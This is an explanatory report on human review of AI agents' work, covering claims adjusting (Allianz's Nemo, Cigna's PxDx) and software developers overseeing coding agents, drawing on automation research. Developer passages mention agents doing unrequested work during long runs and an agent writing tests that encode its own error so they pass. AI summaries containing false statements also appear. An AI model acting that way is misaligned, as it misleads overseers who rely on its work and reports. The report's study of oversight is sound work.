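# How jobs change when AI agents do the work and people review it

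## From doing the work to checking it

In human review of AI agents, software carries out a task and a person checks the result before it takes effect. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a code editor, with little human input. The person checking, called a reviewer, approves, corrects or rejects the agent's output. Many reviewers used to do the task themselves. Claims adjusters, software developers and analysts are all moving into this role. Much of what researchers know about how well people perform it comes from studies of older technology, such as autopilots, alarms and the control rooms of industrial plants.

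A small insurance claim shows the change. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours and the owner, Laura, loses food worth 250 Australian dollars. An adjuster who handles her claim from start to finish reads the policy to see whether it covers the loss, confirms that there was a storm, asks Laura for any missing information, considers whether the claim might be fraudulent, decides on an amount and authorises the payment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, lists much the same duties for American adjusters, plus interviews, inspections and negotiation for larger losses.

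Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows Laura's claim through Project Nemo, a system of seven AI agents that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a matching weather event, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarizes the other agents' decisions. A person reads the summary and makes the payment decision. The claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after Laura files it. Before Nemo, such a claim could take four days or more, because claims teams concentrated on more complex losses after a disaster. Allianz reports an 80 percent cut in processing and settlement time, but doesn't report how often the agents' recommendation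 is wrong.

Adjusters still have the authority to decide claims. Allianz never automates the payout decision, and it holds a claims professional responsible for every one. But the way they reach the decision has changed. An adjuster who has read the policy and spoken to Laura knows the claim firsthand and can start to doubt it at any step. A reviewer starts with a conclusion and a summary from the same system, and has to decide whether to believe the conclusion. Claims examiners have long reviewed and approved adjusters' reports, but those reports came from colleagues who had looked into the loss.

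Agents now take on far larger jobs than this, and they are becoming more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. As jobs get larger, reviewers have to judge results that have more work behind them. In software, the result is usually a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that another developer normally reviews before anyone merges it. For an analyst, it may be a finished report based on sources and calculations.

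### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what goes wrong when people work with automation come from a 1997 research review by Parasuraman and Riley. They sorted the research into four categories: use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

*Use* means an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence use, but Parasuraman and Riley thought use was difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

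*Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Recent writing on AI mostly calls this over-reliance, which is the better term now that "misuse of AI" tends to suggest criminal use. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. Complacency and automation bias both contribute to it. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid. Many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no plan.

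*Disuse*, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring an agent's output when it is right. Some researchers call it under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley traced it largely to false alarms, and traced those to designers who forget how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a detector flags all 10 together with 1 percent of the honest ones. It raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An adjuster who has investigated a few dozen of them will probably stop investigating the rest. A related term, algorithm aversion, means reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err.

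Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who must work with it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An insurer would be abusing automation if it expected each adjuster to sign off several hundred agent summaries a day and then blamed the adjusters for the errors that got through. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A reviewer's record is therefore not a safe measure of the reviewer alone, because a person who approves everything may be keeping up with a quota that somebody else set.

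### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper by a psychologist at University College London, describes how a job becomes a by-product of automation. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In her account, a plant's designer may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for any of them. Broadly, they must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

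Operators need skill to take over a process, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet when operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, since people most easily recall what they use often. They build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency has had no such preparation. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

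Watching an automatic system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious difficulty that the owners installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to make sure it was doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its reasoning step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. The only remedy she saw was to have the computer make decisions using methods and a speed that the operator can follow,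 even where this is technically less efficient.

The paper also gives a good example of disuse. At one automated plant, the night operators took the process off automatic control whenever no manager was there. Bainbridge linked this to how much skill matters to the people who have it. She called a monitoring job without skill "very boring but very responsible".

Only some of this applies to an adjuster with a queue of summaries. The half-hour limit concerns watching a display that barely changes, whereas an adjuster reviews a stream of separate claims. An adjuster can also put a claim on hold to make a phone call, unlike the crew of an aircraft in trouble, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The argument about practice applies almost unchanged. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, new adjusters start on small claims under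 the supervision of an experienced worker and move up to larger ones as they learn. Nemo takes small, simple claims. The adjusters who now approve its recommendations learned the job before it existed, and an insurer that automates entry-level claims will need another way to train their successors. Bainbridge's last irony also applies: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

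A 2012 follow-up, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. Older AI systems typically gave their overseer a single output to check, such as a risk score. An agent produces a long series of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, faster than anyone can read it, and often stops to ask for permission. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the support for their position paper comes from earlier automation and from chatbots. It makes a strong case for expecting people who supervise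 agents to lose skills, but it does not measure how much they lose.

### Trust that matches the machine

If reviewers cannot retrace every step, they have to decide how far to rely on work they cannot see. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave an account of this decision that later researchers still build on. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances determine whether people act on that intention. The distinction between trust and reliance matters in an office because an adjuster who is short of time may approve output she does not trust.

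Lee and See wanted people's trust in automation to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which is trust beyond the system's capabilities, leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust is less trust than the system's capabilities justify, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

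Calibration alone is a coarse standard, so Lee and See added resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates better automation from worse. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 99% of the time hardly more than one that is right 80% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A reviewer of Nemo's output with high specificity might accept the weather agent's output without checking it, look harder at the fraud agent's, and check the coverage agent's closely in the week after the policy wording changed.

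To make such distinctions, a person needs information about the automation. Lee and See name three kinds: what it has achieved so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. An adjuster who knows only that the last few hundred summaries were fine is relying on the first kind alone.

Trusting people do not necessarily make poor monitors. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more study.

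### Over-reliance, disuse and appropriate reliance

A reviewer can trust an agent exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still miss its errors. If the agent is right in 95 cases out of 100, the reviewer might reasonably approve everything, including the five wrong cases. Recent research has therefore turned to appropriate reliance, which means accepting each output that is right and overturning each one that is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. They argue that asking people how much they trust a system does not reveal whether they rely on it appropriately, and they found no agreement on what to measure instead. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

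The reviewer's choice and the quality of the output combine to give four possible results. The numbers in the table come from an invented example in which an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong.

| | Agent is right (950) | Agent is wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Appropriate reliance: 855 | Over-reliance: 40 |
| **Reviewer overturns** | Disuse: 95 | Appropriate reliance: 10 |

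Without review, 50 of the decisions would be wrong. The reviewer corrects 10 of them and leaves the other 40 unchanged. She also overturns 95 decisions that were right. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to 135, and the error rate from 5 percent to 13.5 percent.

The same reviewer is both too trusting and too suspicious, and a separate rate measures each fault. Her catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong outputs that she detects and corrects, is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. Her false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, is 95 out of 950, or 10 percent. Her false overrides leave more decisions wrong than her missed errors do, because the agent's correct outputs outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1. If she had caught all 50 errors and kept the same false override rate, 95 decisions would still be wrong, nearly twice as many as with no reviewer.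 Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the agent is as well as on how good the reviewer is. It also depends on how serious the errors are. The example treats them all as equal, but an insurer may well prefer several small overpayments to one wrongful refusal. Real decisions are also not always a yes or no, since a reviewer can correct one figure in a report and leave the rest.

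Dzindolet and colleagues found both over-reliance and disuse in the laboratory. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid answered before they did, and it was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so over-reliance was more frequent, but disuse was not rare. In related experiments, the students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers. The comparison is loose, because one experiment counted errors on each slide and the others recorded a single choice, but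 it suggests that people's trust in an aid depends on how the work is arranged.

An experimenter in a laboratory knows which slides contain a soldier, but a claims manager doesn't know which of an agent's outputs are wrong. The manager can see the override rate, which is the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. The reviewer in the table corrected an error in only 10 of her 105 interventions, yet her override rate of 10.5 percent could make her look diligent. To learn more, an employer can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and test whether reviewers notice them. This detects only over-reliance. To detect disuse, the employer also needs cases that it knows the agent got right.

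## How claims adjusters' work changes

Insurers are changing the adjuster's job in two ways. Some have AI agents prepare a recommendation and ask an adjuster to approve it, as Allianz does in Project Nemo. Others let software settle simple claims from start to finish and give adjusters the claims it cannot settle. Either way, adjusters spend less time gathering facts and building files.

### A claim in Project Nemo

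The spoiled-food claims that Nemo handles are small and arrive all at once after a storm. Customers ask for 500 Australian dollars or less in 95 percent of cases, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, an account of the company's rules for AI.

On a claim like Laura's, most of Nemo's seven agents do work that an adjuster would otherwise do, from checking the policy to working out the amount. The audit agent's summary amounts to an adjuster's file note. Only the planner and the cyber agent have no obvious counterpart in the old job. The planner coordinates the other agents, and an adjuster who handles a whole claim has nobody to coordinate.

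The summary of Laura's claim would presumably contain only conclusions: her policy covers the loss, a storm struck at the right time and place, nothing suggests fraud, and Allianz owes her 250 dollars. To check one, the reviewer would have to open the policy or the weather record and repeat some of the work that Allianz built Nemo to save.

The reviewer then decides whether to pay. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, so other reviewers probably see almost nothing but recommendations to pay. This means the experienced handlers review the claims where a mistake would hurt a customer. A wrong payment costs Allianz a few hundred dollars, and the customer who receives it is unlikely to complain. Allianz also trains employees to challenge the agents' recommendations, and managers use dashboards to compare AI output with actual outcomes.

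Allianz says in its description of Nemo that these claims used to take four days or more, but puts the figure at around seven days in its account of its AI rules. Claims under 500 dollars now take less than a day. The agents need under five minutes, so nearly all of that time passes after they finish, while the claim waits for a person or for the payment to go through. Faster agents would save little time, so an insurer that wanted to save more would have to look at how long the human review takes.

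Reviewers are under the most pressure after a storm, when Nemo may process thousands of claims. In a hypothetical case where five reviewers split 3,000 claims in one day, each working eight hours without a break, they would have 48 seconds per claim. Allianz's accounts do not give the real numbers. That might be enough time for a claim for a refrigerator full of spoiled food, but Allianz is also exploring agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage assessments, and a reviewer has much more to check in a claim for a damaged roof.

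### Claims that no person reviews

Outside Nemo, Allianz makes some payouts without a person in charge. Its German pet insurance business processed 49.7 percent of claims fully automatically in 2025. In Allianz's description of this kind of processing, the customer uploads a document such as an invoice, and character-recognition software extracts the details. AI models then check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, it sends the case to a person. Allianz pays simple pet claims within a few hours.

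The American insurer Lemonade has promised since its founding in 2015 to replace bureaucracy with bots. By the end of 2025, its chatbot took 96 percent of first reports and automation handled about 55 percent of all claims, according to the WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026). The 55 percent can't be used to rank Lemonade against Allianz, because Allianz's figure covers one product in one country and Lemonade's covers everything it sells.

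According to Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*, handling a pet claim cost the company 44 US dollars in 2021 and 14 in 2025. From the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025, Lemonade added 1.2 million customers while its headcount fell by 6 percent. Lemonade credits AI and automation for both trends. These figures don't measure accuracy, since handling a claim costs the same whether or not the software settles it correctly.

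When the software cannot settle a pet claim, an employee reads the invoice and the policy and decides the claim much as she would have before, so she is not really a reviewer. Her cases are probably harder on average, but she still knows them firsthand. She never sees the claims that the software settled confidently but wrongly. Nemo's reviewers do see such claims, though they may not catch the errors.

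Allianz might lose little money by paying small food claims without review, but it says it has a person review them for sound governance, trust and responsibility. A company can reasonably want somebody to answer for each decision even if that person rarely changes one, but it shouldn't count that person's approval as evidence that the decision was right.

### What is left for the adjuster

In bigger claims, such as those for bodily injury, software prepares much of the file and the adjuster decides what to do with it. *The Adjuster's Year Ahead*, an opinion piece in Claims Journal, lists tasks that software now does for adjusters: taking the first report of a loss, summarizing medical records, checking coverage, spotting duplicate claims, reviewing minor property damage, and writing routine letters and diary notes. Its author, Rami Hashish, is a forensic biomechanist who runs Silent Witness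 and has worked on roughly 1,000 injury and product liability matters. Taylor adds that AI tools may estimate a payout from photos or videos of a damaged home, which an insurer would once have sent someone to inspect.

The adjuster then mainly judges whether the prepared file makes sense. Suppose a driver claims for shoulder surgery after a slow collision in a car park, and the AI summary of her medical records gets every date right. The adjuster still has to ask whether such a light impact could have caused the injury, and whether the driver had hurt the same shoulder before. If the summary leaves out an earlier injury, the adjuster has no particular reason to look for it. Someone who had read all 400 pages of the records might have found it by chance.

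Negotiation stays with people too. In mediation, an adjuster who makes an offer has to judge whether the other side's reaction is sincere. Someone also has to tell claimants in person that the insurer will not pay. Geoffrey Conrad, a claims executive in Alabama, told Taylor that when his own house burned down 25 years ago, he needed a person to make sure that he and his family were safe. An estimate generated from photographs would not have done that. Hashish expects these parts of the job to matter more as the routine parts shrink.

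Adjusters must also defend reasoning they did not produce. Hashish writes that claimants' lawyers now ask about an insurer's AI tools in written questions, in depositions and at mediation. The claim file matters most in bad-faith cases, where a policyholder accuses the insurer of handling a claim unreasonably. An adjuster may have to explain how a model valued an injury by comparing it with other cases, the model's limits, and why its answer applies to this claimant. Hashish compares this to the work of an expert witness and says many adjusters could not name the models they use.

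He advises adjusters to write down their reasons for every override. An adjuster might record that the tool put the probability of a soft-tissue injury at 87 percent, and that she disagreed after looking at the scans. A note is just as useful when she agrees with the tool, because without one nobody can tell later whether she checked the output before accepting it.

Hashish probably sees more trouble than a typical adjuster, because experts like him work on disputed claims. He gives no data for his estimate that algorithms are very good at 80 percent of a file and unreliable on the rest. But adjusters describe similar problems. Ahmad Jackson told Taylor that his former employer, a major insurer, used AI to take first reports, and that he and his colleagues then had to reroute many misclassified claims. He also found false statements in AI summaries, sometimes after he had passed them on to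 claimants or their lawyers, who were furious with him. Claims Journal, reporting on reviews of employers, quotes a worker who often spent 15 to 20 minutes correcting mistakes made by AI. These accounts show that checking and correcting can become a job of its own, but not how common this is, especially since nearly all the adjusters who write about AI in the employer reviews are hostile to it.

Some adjusters had already stopped inspecting damage in person for reasons other than AI. Claims Journal's *What’s Happening in The Claims Profession?* (2025) reported that more insurers were asking field adjusters only to photograph, measure and report the damage, and leaving the rest to desk adjusters. Desk adjusters already rely on a colleague's record, but they can call that colleague to ask about details it leaves out, such as how a room smelled.

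### Jobs and job postings

US employers are advertising fewer jobs for adjusters, with the steepest fall in entry-level jobs. The most detailed figures come from a 2026 study by Chris Martin of the employer-review site Glassdoor and Feliz Aidala of the job site Indeed, who used Indeed's job postings and government payroll data. Claims Journal, Carrier Management and Insurance Business (*Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*) reported the results.

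| Measure | Adjusters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All job postings, compared with the post-pandemic peak | Down 55% | Down 36% across the labour market |
| Entry-level postings, since early 2024 | Down nearly 50% | Down 15% for all entry-level jobs |
| Senior postings, compared with 2017 | Up about 80% | |
| Employment in the claims adjusting industry, year to May 2026 | Down 21% | Down 2.5% in insurance carriers and related activities |

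Reports of the study disagree about when entry-level postings began to fall. Claims Journal and Insurance Business say early 2024, while Taylor and Carrier Management say 2025. Early 2024 seems more likely, because the reports that use that date also give the 15 percent fall for comparison. The date affects how much of the fall AI agents could explain. Allianz launched Nemo, its first integrated system of agents, only in July 2025. If other insurers adopted agents at about the same time, agents cannot have started a decline that began in early 2024, although simpler AI tools might have contributed.

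The 21 percent fall in employment covers only the claims adjusting industry, meaning firms whose main business is to investigate and settle claims. It leaves out the many adjusters who work directly for insurers. Claims Journal reports that the industry lost 13,100 jobs in a year, which implies that it started with about 62,000. An earlier government projection, which Taylor cites, equated a 5 percent fall in the number of adjusters with 18,900 jobs, which implies a total somewhere near 380,000 across all employers.

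Official projections for the whole occupation are much milder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators to fall by 6 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to Insurance Business. It still expects about 21,600 openings a year, because people will retire or change jobs. Taylor's 5 percent comes from projections that the bureau replaced in August 2026.

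Neither projection is much help in predicting the effects of a rapid change in technology. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the release that accompanied the new figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI conservatively. It adds that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. The 6 percent is therefore better read as an estimate of what would happen if AI changed claims work about as quickly as earlier technology did.

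Several other causes could explain part of the decline. Claims Journal reported in October 2025 that the number of claims had fallen even though catastrophes had increased. No hurricane had made landfall in the United States that year, and many claims from earlier hurricanes were below the deductible or were for flood damage the policy did not cover. The drop in claims is especially relevant to the 21 percent figure, because insurers often hire outside adjusting firms to handle the rush after a disaster. Insurers were also trying to cut the cost of adjusting claims, and employers in general were hiring less.

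Postings for junior adjusters began to fall in early 2024, which a quiet hurricane season would not explain. Junior adjusters also did much worse than other beginners, so a general slowdown is not enough to explain the fall. Martin and Aidala suggest that experienced adjusters can now automate the tasks that insurers used to give to junior ones. The strong demand for senior staff fits that explanation, but it would also fit a decision to save money by not training anyone, and their study does not separate the two. Whatever the cause, fewer beginners are getting the simple cases on which adjusters used to learn.

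In a survey by Aon and the Jacobson Group, cited by Insurance Business, 49 percent of insurers expected to increase their staff over the next year and 11 percent expected to reduce it. Claims was among the areas where they most needed people. The people they hire may oversee work that AI does. According to Carrier Management, Indeed classes 70 percent of the skills in insurance roles as ones where AI could lead and a person would oversee it. This is a judgement about what AI could do, not a measure of how insurers already divide the work.

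### What a signature is worth

A reviewer's signature is supposed to show that a person made the decision. The best-documented test of this involves Cigna, a large US health insurer, and its system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent. It checks claims against a list Cigna drew up of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim matches the list, the system can approve it automatically. Otherwise, it sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

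In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal Cigna documents about these denials. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Each month the directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

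Cigna's system saved money because it was fast. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it before the insurer denies it. Former executives told ProPublica that this can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for cheap tests made more sense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system's list. It estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Spending $100 to review each claim would have used up most of that saving, and a full review would have cost more than the denial saved.

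A decision signed this quickly can be correct, because reading the patient's file will not change the answer if the treatment really is unnecessary for the diagnosis on the claim. Review is useful when the file contains a reason for the treatment that the list does not allow for. For example, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, Cigna paid after an independent reviewer looked at his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

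Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. ProPublica's report does not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

Cigna told ProPublica that this reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the company had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that directors approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It also argues that directors can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence.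 In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

Cigna has a point that a doctor need not reconsider the medical literature every time. But its description of the review does not mention the patient's medical records, which decided van Terheyden's case. A director who sees only the codes and the policy can confirm that the system applied the list correctly, but cannot tell whether the patient is an exception to it.

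Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

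The ruling is narrower than that phrase might suggest. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on them. A claim that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plan survived, as did a claim under California's unfair competition law.

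The case was still open in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs remaining. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties asked the court to let them argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of a larger class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

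### State laws on who may deny a claim

The California plaintiffs also rely on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code. According to their complaint, the law requires that a licensed physician who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues make any decision to deny or modify care as medically unnecessary. The law specifies who must decide but leaves open how much that physician must do.

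Other rules are more specific about how the review must be done. California regulations require insurers to carry out a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to see how a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's law on group health plans requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator said that doctors would find it difficult to meet this standard if they simply approved the software's output.

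Since then, several states have passed laws with automated review in mind, and they ask for different things:

- California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances.
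- Arizona's HB 2175, enacted in 2025, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.
- Texas's SB 815, also enacted in 2025, restricts the software more than it instructs the reviewer. Those who review care for insurers may not use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

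California's law is the most specific about what evidence the doctor must consider. A doctor who looked only at the codes and the coverage policy would apparently violate it, because she would not have considered the patient's history. Arizona's wording emphasizes independence more, which is harder to verify, because even 10,000 consecutive agreements with the software would not show whether a doctor had judged the cases herself. The Texas law avoids that problem by keeping the software out of the decision, but it then depends heavily on how preparing a case is distinguished from deciding it. For example, a system that picks out which claims a doctor should consider denying has arguably already made part of the decision.

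All three laws cover only medical decisions in health insurance, so they do not protect a homeowner whose insurer refuses to pay for a roof. They also do not set a minimum time for each case. To show that its doctors had really reviewed their denials, an insurer would need a record of which documents each doctor opened and why the doctor agreed with the denial. According to ProPublica, Cigna's scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared.

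## How software developers' work changes

Developers reviewed one another's pull requests long before AI agents could write any. These reviews caught defects and kept the team familiar with its code. A developer who gives a task to an agent now has to check code she did not write before a colleague reviews her pull request, and the colleague has more to read. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a report from the code-hosting site GitHub that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

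### Four kinds of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. The developers oversaw the agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

Setting limits means configuring the agent before giving it a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file that explained the codebase to the agent, and called it the most important asset in the setup. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did, because an agent might follow its instructions or do something unrelated.

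Planning with the agent takes more effort. The developer drafts a plan with the agent and breaks the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One participant had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large job, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. Another wrote the central piece of code without the agent when its plan kept misunderstanding the task, then let it do the rest. Developers also find it hard to know how much detail to give. If a developer asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write code that always stops at T, when a good programmer would have made the length of the stop a setting.

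People also make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched an agent run. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so a glance at the log seemed enough. Some looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that went on too long. One had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for. Another found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

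The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the code was unfamiliar. One participant spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each correction also led to more reviewing, because an agent may change other code while fixing a problem.

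Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part. The other five participants described similar experiences, but they are a small sample. The four categories also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they may not describe how people supervise the longer jobs that agents do now.

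### Shortcuts in reviewing

No participant could check everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that made reviewing manageable.

Some developers assumed that if the plan looked right, the agent had followed it and the code was sound. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from a good plan, and reviewing the plan won't reveal that.

Many developers treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test result takes seconds to read, and a failed test shows where to look. One developer argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That is hard to guarantee. Suppose an agent adds a discount to an online shop and wrongly applies it to the delivery charge as well. If the same agent writes the test, it may well enter the same wrong total as the correct answer, and the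 test will pass.

Developers also skimmed, scanning function names for anything that didn't belong or comparing the agent's summary with its changes. One asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large pull request. Such a diagram shows missing connections quickly, but only if the agent draws it correctly.

The developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Reading every line is a weak safeguard for someone who can't recognise a mistake. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but less if they share a misunderstanding.

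Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that do more than anyone can follow. That seems right, although the interviews did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

Developers say they review AI-written pull requests more strictly than human-written ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both kinds of change. For AI-written changes, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence. When asked what would be enough to approve a change, 55.2 percent chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones. Fewer relied on test coverage for AI-written changes. The share who would block approval if they remained unsure was 43.9 percent for AI-written changes and 19.4 percent for human-written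 ones.

The two studies may not conflict. The interviews were largely about developers checking work they had assigned to an agent themselves, while the survey was about judging a submitted change, often with no clear idea of who had checked it or who would maintain it. But a survey records the standards people believe they apply, and they may be less strict when 20 pull requests are waiting.

### Approving more and interrupting more

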